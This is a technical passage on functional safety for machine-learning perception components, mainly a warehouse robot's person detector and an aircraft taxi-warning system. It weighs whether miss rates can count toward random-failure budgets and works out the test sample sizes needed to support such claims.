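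The report also shows the limits of this approach. The National Academies call for components with verified accuracy throughout their operating domain, but acknowledge that a component's validity depends on assumptions nobody can check before deployment, because the training data may lack a kind of variation that matters. They therefore require systems in open environments to detect new situations after release, collect data on them and retrain. They expect industrial robots and warehouse vehicles to have more predictable surroundings than a self-driving car, so the robot's catalogue could come closer to being complete.

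## Whether the remaining errors can be given a failure rate

Suppose the warehouse team has written its ODD, collected pictures of kneeling workers, trained the detector under a plan and tested it once on untouched data, but the detector still occasionally misses someone. IEC 61508 lets developers leave systematic failures out of the SIL calculation if they have followed the prescribed methods, but that omission is hard to defend when the model missed people in its acceptance test. Some safety engineers therefore propose estimating the rate of the remaining misses, as they would for contactor failures, and adding it to the hardware failure rate.

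### The argument and its premises

The proposal rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developers have found and removed the systematic causes of error, so the remaining errors show no pattern that anyone can identify.
2. The people and scenes that the robot encounters follow a stable distribution.
3. The test sample represents that distribution.
4. The measured miss rate therefore predicts the rate in operation, and developers can count it against the budget for random failures.

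An obvious objection is that a frozen detector does nothing at random. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, answers it by placing the randomness in the inputs. If Pr(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and e(x) is 1 when the model gets x wrong and 0 when it gets it right, then

P(failure) = Σ e(x) · Pr(x)

The detector determines e(x) and the warehouse determines Pr(x), so the failure probability applies to a detector in a particular warehouse. This is why the miss rate in the earlier example rose from 0.5% to 4.1% at the site with floor-level shelves.

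### Charging the misses to the random-failure budget

Braband and Schäbe (2020) observe in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that many machine-learning models are statistical models. Training a network resembles fitting a line to points, and a statistician can estimate how far off the line is likely to be. Braband and Schäbe want the assessor to analyse the model, assign it part of the budget for dangerous random failures, and then assess it like any other complicated mathematical model, except that its behaviour is probabilistic.

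In their example, a program sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measured number, which follows a normal distribution in each class. The program answers "left" up to a threshold z and "right" above it. If the dangerous mistake is to call a left object "right", its probability is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m) / σ)

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the left objects, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The developers have to estimate m and σ from a sample. To be safe, they replace each estimate with the least favourable value in its confidence range. Each range has a probability γ of not containing the true value, so Braband and Schäbe use α + 2γ as the total failure probability.

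At SIL 1 in low-demand operation, a safety function may fail on at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe give half of this budget to the hardware and half to the classifier:

0.05 = α + 2γ = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125

Braband and Schäbe leave the rest of the calculation to the reader. If the developers knew m and σ exactly, they could use the whole 0.05 for α, and the threshold would have to be 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. If they estimated both from 101 left objects, it would have to be about 2.6 estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean. At SIL 4, where the limit is 0.0001, the same method gives about 6.1. A sample of 101 objects provides no evidence about measurements that far from the mean, so the SIL 4 result depends entirely on assuming a normal distribution. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the true model is known.

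Braband and Schäbe use four small data sets by the statistician Francis Anscombe to illustrate what can go wrong in practice. The sets have nearly identical summary statistics, but a straight line suits only one of them. In the others, the points follow a curve, a single outlier tilts the line, or one distant point determines its slope. Braband and Schäbe conclude that developers need the right type of model, representative data, a way to detect outliers and a justified measure of fit. They also want the model either to classify all its training data correctly or to have an error probability that developers can calculate well. Their reason is that when one point near the boundary is misclassified, the whole region around it may be too.

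More flexible models are harder to check against these conditions, so Braband and Schäbe suggest restricting the types of model used in critical systems. Alternatively, they suggest making a conventional monitor, like the one Morikawa and Matsubara propose, fully responsible for safety.

Clause 10.2.5 of the technical report (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) cites their paper and follows much of its reasoning. It notes that developers typically describe a model's performance statistically when the inputs have many dimensions. Testing gives no hard upper bound on the error rate, but for a given distribution of inputs, developers can determine a confidence interval for the maximum error if the test data are similar enough to the data in operation.

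The clause lists two of Braband and Schäbe's three assessment steps: analysing the model and treating it as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour. It omits the step that assigns the model part of the random-failure budget. Developers can therefore cite the clause to justify measuring an error rate, but not to justify adding that rate to the hardware's failure rate.

### How systematic failures affect the probability itself

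Hardware failure rates also depend on conditions. In *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, Schäbe discusses only hardware and asks when engineers can apply a probability measured in one setting to another. He identifies two ways this can go wrong.

In some cases, the probability no longer applies. If a device can't withstand the high voltage of a railway's traction supply and nothing separates the two, it fails immediately, whatever failure rate the laboratory measured. In other cases, the probability still applies but has a different value, for example when a mechanical part carries a heavier load than it did in the laboratory.

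Both have parallels in the warehouse. A camera update that swaps red and blue might make the detector miss almost everyone, which would make the old miss rate useless. The floor-level shelves changed the miss rate, but the team could still measure the new one.

On this account, measures against systematic failures also help keep the probability calculation valid. One example is burn-in, where new components are run for a while so that the weak ones fail before delivery. This removes the early failures that would contradict the assumption of a constant failure rate. Schäbe finds that IEC 61508 requires burn-in at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but the railway and aviation standards he examined do not mention it.

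He attributes such differences to experts having compiled the measures from experience, without relating each one to its effect on the probability. Nobody has proved that the measures are sufficient, and it seems impossible to him to quantify how far systematic failures change a calculated probability. If engineers can't prove that the measures are sufficient for hardware, developers have even less reason to assume that good data and careful training have left only patternless errors in a neural network.

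### The case against a failure rate

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* rejects random-failure methods for software and machine learning. A mean time between failures is meaningful for hardware because engineers have measured how often each part fails, but software fails because of its design. According to the paper, measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible, and trying to do so does not help find the design faults responsible. The paper argues that the problem is worse for machine-learning models because of their scale and complexity.

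This objection is serious for the person detector because its miss rate depends on who walks past, which can differ between warehouses. A contactor's failure rate depends mainly on wear, so it will be similar in another warehouse with the same workload. Contactors also wear out at different times, whereas robots running the same model all have the same weakness from the first day.

A budget can also discourage repairs, because the team may accept a fixable defect once the misses fit within it. The random-failure budget exists because nobody can eliminate wear, but the team can collect more pictures of crouching people if the model misses them.

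Like Morikawa and Matsubara, the paper considers a rigorous process insufficient, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. It calls for formal methods to also cover where the data comes from and how it is processed.

The claim that measurement is infeasible is too strong. Schäbe points out that a systematic failure has a definite cause but can still occur at a random time, because the environment triggers it at random. The frequency of such a failure is easy to calculate for the robot whose engineers measured its braking distance without a load. If one trip in 200 carries a full load, and somebody steps out at short range on one trip in 1,000, independently of the load, the robot stops too late about once in 200,000 trips. The opposing paper's method also requires an estimate of likelihood, because it rates risks by multiplying severity by probability. The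 paper leaves the method of determining that probability to others.

The objection that a failure rate does not reveal causes is sound, and more testing of the same kind will not resolve it. Developers have to look for groups with high miss rates and fix those weaknesses before they measure the remaining error rate. They should not count a known weakness that they can fix as part of the allowed failure rate, however little it adds to the average.

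### How many failure-free trials a claim needs

Suppose the detector finds everyone in n independent encounters. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a miss rate of at most p with 95% confidence, the developers need this chance to be no more than 5%, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is close to 3/p. The table also shows how many encounters they need if the detector misses one person during the test.

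| Claimed miss rate per encounter | Encounters needed with no misses | Encounters needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |
| One in ten million | about 30 million | about 47 million |

A detector with a true miss rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the claimed maximum of 0.001, still has about a one-in-four chance of failing such a test by missing at least one person in 2,995 encounters.

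The robot's SIL 2 function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If ten people an hour step into its path, as in the earlier threshold example, and every miss counts as a dangerous failure, the miss rate has to be below one in ten million. To show this, the developers need about 30 million encounters without a miss. Staging one encounter a minute, day and night, would take 57 years. If they allocate half the allowed failure rate to the hardware, as Braband and Schäbe do, they need 60 million encounters.

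Experience in service is the other possible source of evidence. Braband and Schäbe give 3 million failure-free hours as the minimum for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. These figures do not follow the same rule. At 95% confidence, 300 million hours support the upper limit on the failure rate for SIL 4, but the upper limit for SIL 1 needs only 300,000 hours. Three million hours correspond to SIL 2, the level assumed for the robot. A fleet of a hundred robots would take about 3.4 years of continuous driving to accumulate them. Retraining the detector during that time would restart the count, and somebody would have to notice every miss.

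### Several images of the same person

Developers might hope to reach such low rates by combining images. Suppose the detector misses a person in 1% of images, and the robot fails to stop only if it misses the person in five images in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability is

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

If they are fully dependent, a miss in one image means a miss in all five, and the probability is still 0.01. The two answers differ by a factor of 100 million for the same single-image test result.

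A small amount of dependence is enough to spoil the calculation. Let c be the share of encounters in which all five images give the same result, for example because the person stands still in poor light. In the other encounters, the images are independent. The probability of missing the person in all five is then

c · 0.01 + (1 − c) · 10⁻¹⁰

If c is 1%, the probability is about one in 10,000, a million times higher than under full independence. To keep it below twice the independent figure, the developers would have to show that fewer than one encounter in 100 million is of the dependent kind, which is harder than testing the stopping function directly.

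The unit of testing should therefore be the whole encounter, from the moment the person comes into view until the robot stops. This makes the test larger, but the developers no longer have to assume anything about how the images within an encounter are related.

### An emergency-braking example from aviation

Pai relates a system's safety target to its miss rate for single images. The system warns pilots if their aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign while taxiing. It can also apply the brakes, but the analysis covers only the warning. A camera sends images to a neural network that looks for the sign. Because the pilots also watch for signs, the safety assessment rates a faulty warning as a minor failure. The network and the software around it may fail to report a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000.

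The system has to detect the sign from up to 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the three seconds allowed for the pilot's reaction and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves about 1.2 seconds for the twelve images on which the decision depends. Ordinary software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so the warning fails if the network misses it in seven or more. If each image has an independent miss probability p, then

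P(no warning) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of twelve. The result reaches the target at p = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten thus seems good enough for a system that may fail only once in 5,000 operations.

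Fault trees in aviation normally assign probabilities only to hardware failures. Pai also includes the network's insufficient performance, and justifies this with the definition of failure probability given earlier.

The independence of the twelve images is harder to justify. Pai acknowledges that they form a correlated sequence, so the formula's assumption of independence is false. The analysis keeps the assumption because it uses the formula only to set requirements. Developers must verify the finished system on realistic, dependent images, and may not use the formula as evidence that the system meets its target.

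Pai also argues that random misses fall between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst case, in which it is consistently wrong. Requirements based on random misses would therefore be the minimum that the system needs. But they may be too weak if the real network behaves more like the worst case.

The restriction on verification is essential, because a network can meet the single-image requirement while the system fails its target. Suppose that low sun affects 1% of approaches, and that the network misses the sign in 90% of images from those approaches and about 9% of images from the rest. The average miss rate is 10%, as required. But the warning fails in nearly every approach with low sun, and therefore in about 1% of all approaches, which is 50 times the permitted rate. If all twelve images in an approach always gave the same result, the warning would fail in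 10% of approaches, 500 times the permitted rate.

Pai's analysis also calculates how many images the test needs. With a tolerance ε and a permitted chance δ of exceeding it, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai chooses δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.012, half the margin between 0.124 and 0.1, which requires 26,393 independent samples. The simplest way to get these is to take one image per approach. A team with that many recordings could instead keep all twelve images from each and test the system's target directly, which requires about 15,000 approaches without a failure. The single-image requirement is still useful during development for checking whether the network is roughly good enough.

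Pai adds that the miss rate is constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable, so the safety assessment has to state the period for which the figure applies. The analysis also leaves out false alarms, and Pai acknowledges that this makes its requirements too optimistic. The target does not apply to the warehouse robot, which has no pilot watching for people.

### Which premises the practices support

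Developers spend most of their work on the premise that systematic causes have been removed, but an estimate of the average miss rate does not strictly need it. A rate measured on a random sample of encounters already includes the misses among crouching people. Removing the causes makes the rate less sensitive to change. If the detector missed every kind of person equally often, its miss rate would be the same at every site, whatever the mix of people. Data preparation and training bring the detector closer to this by reducing the differences between groups that somebody has identified, but they do much less for groups that nobody has thought of.

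How stable the inputs are depends on the specification and on controls after release. An ODD with enforced limits keeps the robot out of dark halls and wet yards. It states which postures may occur but usually not how often. Leaving out the frequencies matters little for a claimed miss rate of 1%, but a great deal for one in ten million. If one encounter in a million is of a new kind, and the detector misses 10% of the people involved, these misses alone use up the entire SIL 2 budget. A fleet of a hundred robots, each meeting ten people an hour, would have such an encounter about once every six weeks of continuous operation, and a monthly sample of 500 images would almost never include one.

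Data preparation most strongly supports the premise that the test sample is representative. Sampling randomly, splitting data by person or site, and weighting estimates by how common each group is all bring the test closer to real operation. Training discipline ensures that the team tests one frozen version once, instead of testing twenty and choosing one that may have scored best by luck.

The calculation also requires independent trials, a condition that the usual statement of the argument tends to omit. Testing whole encounters deals with the dependence between successive images, but the encounters themselves may not be independent. If 500 staff account for all 3 million encounters in a test, the robots have met each person an average of 6,000 times. If the detector consistently misses certain people because of their build or clothing, the sample size for that error is only 500. A perfect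 result then shows only that the error affects fewer than about 0.6% of people like these staff, so the detector could still consistently miss a new employee.

The premises are therefore plausible enough to support a miss rate of 0.01 or 0.001 per encounter at a particular site for a limited period, but not a rate of one in ten million. To claim that rate, the developers would have to know far more about the inputs and have far more independent trials.

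The lower level of evidence also may not relax the target for a backup system. Suppose the developers have shown a miss rate of at most 0.001 and add a conventional scanner to stop the robot for people the detector misses. With ten people an hour, the scanner may have to act 0.01 times an hour, or about 88 times a year if the robot runs continuously. This is still high-demand operation, so the scanner has to meet the full SIL 2 target by itself.
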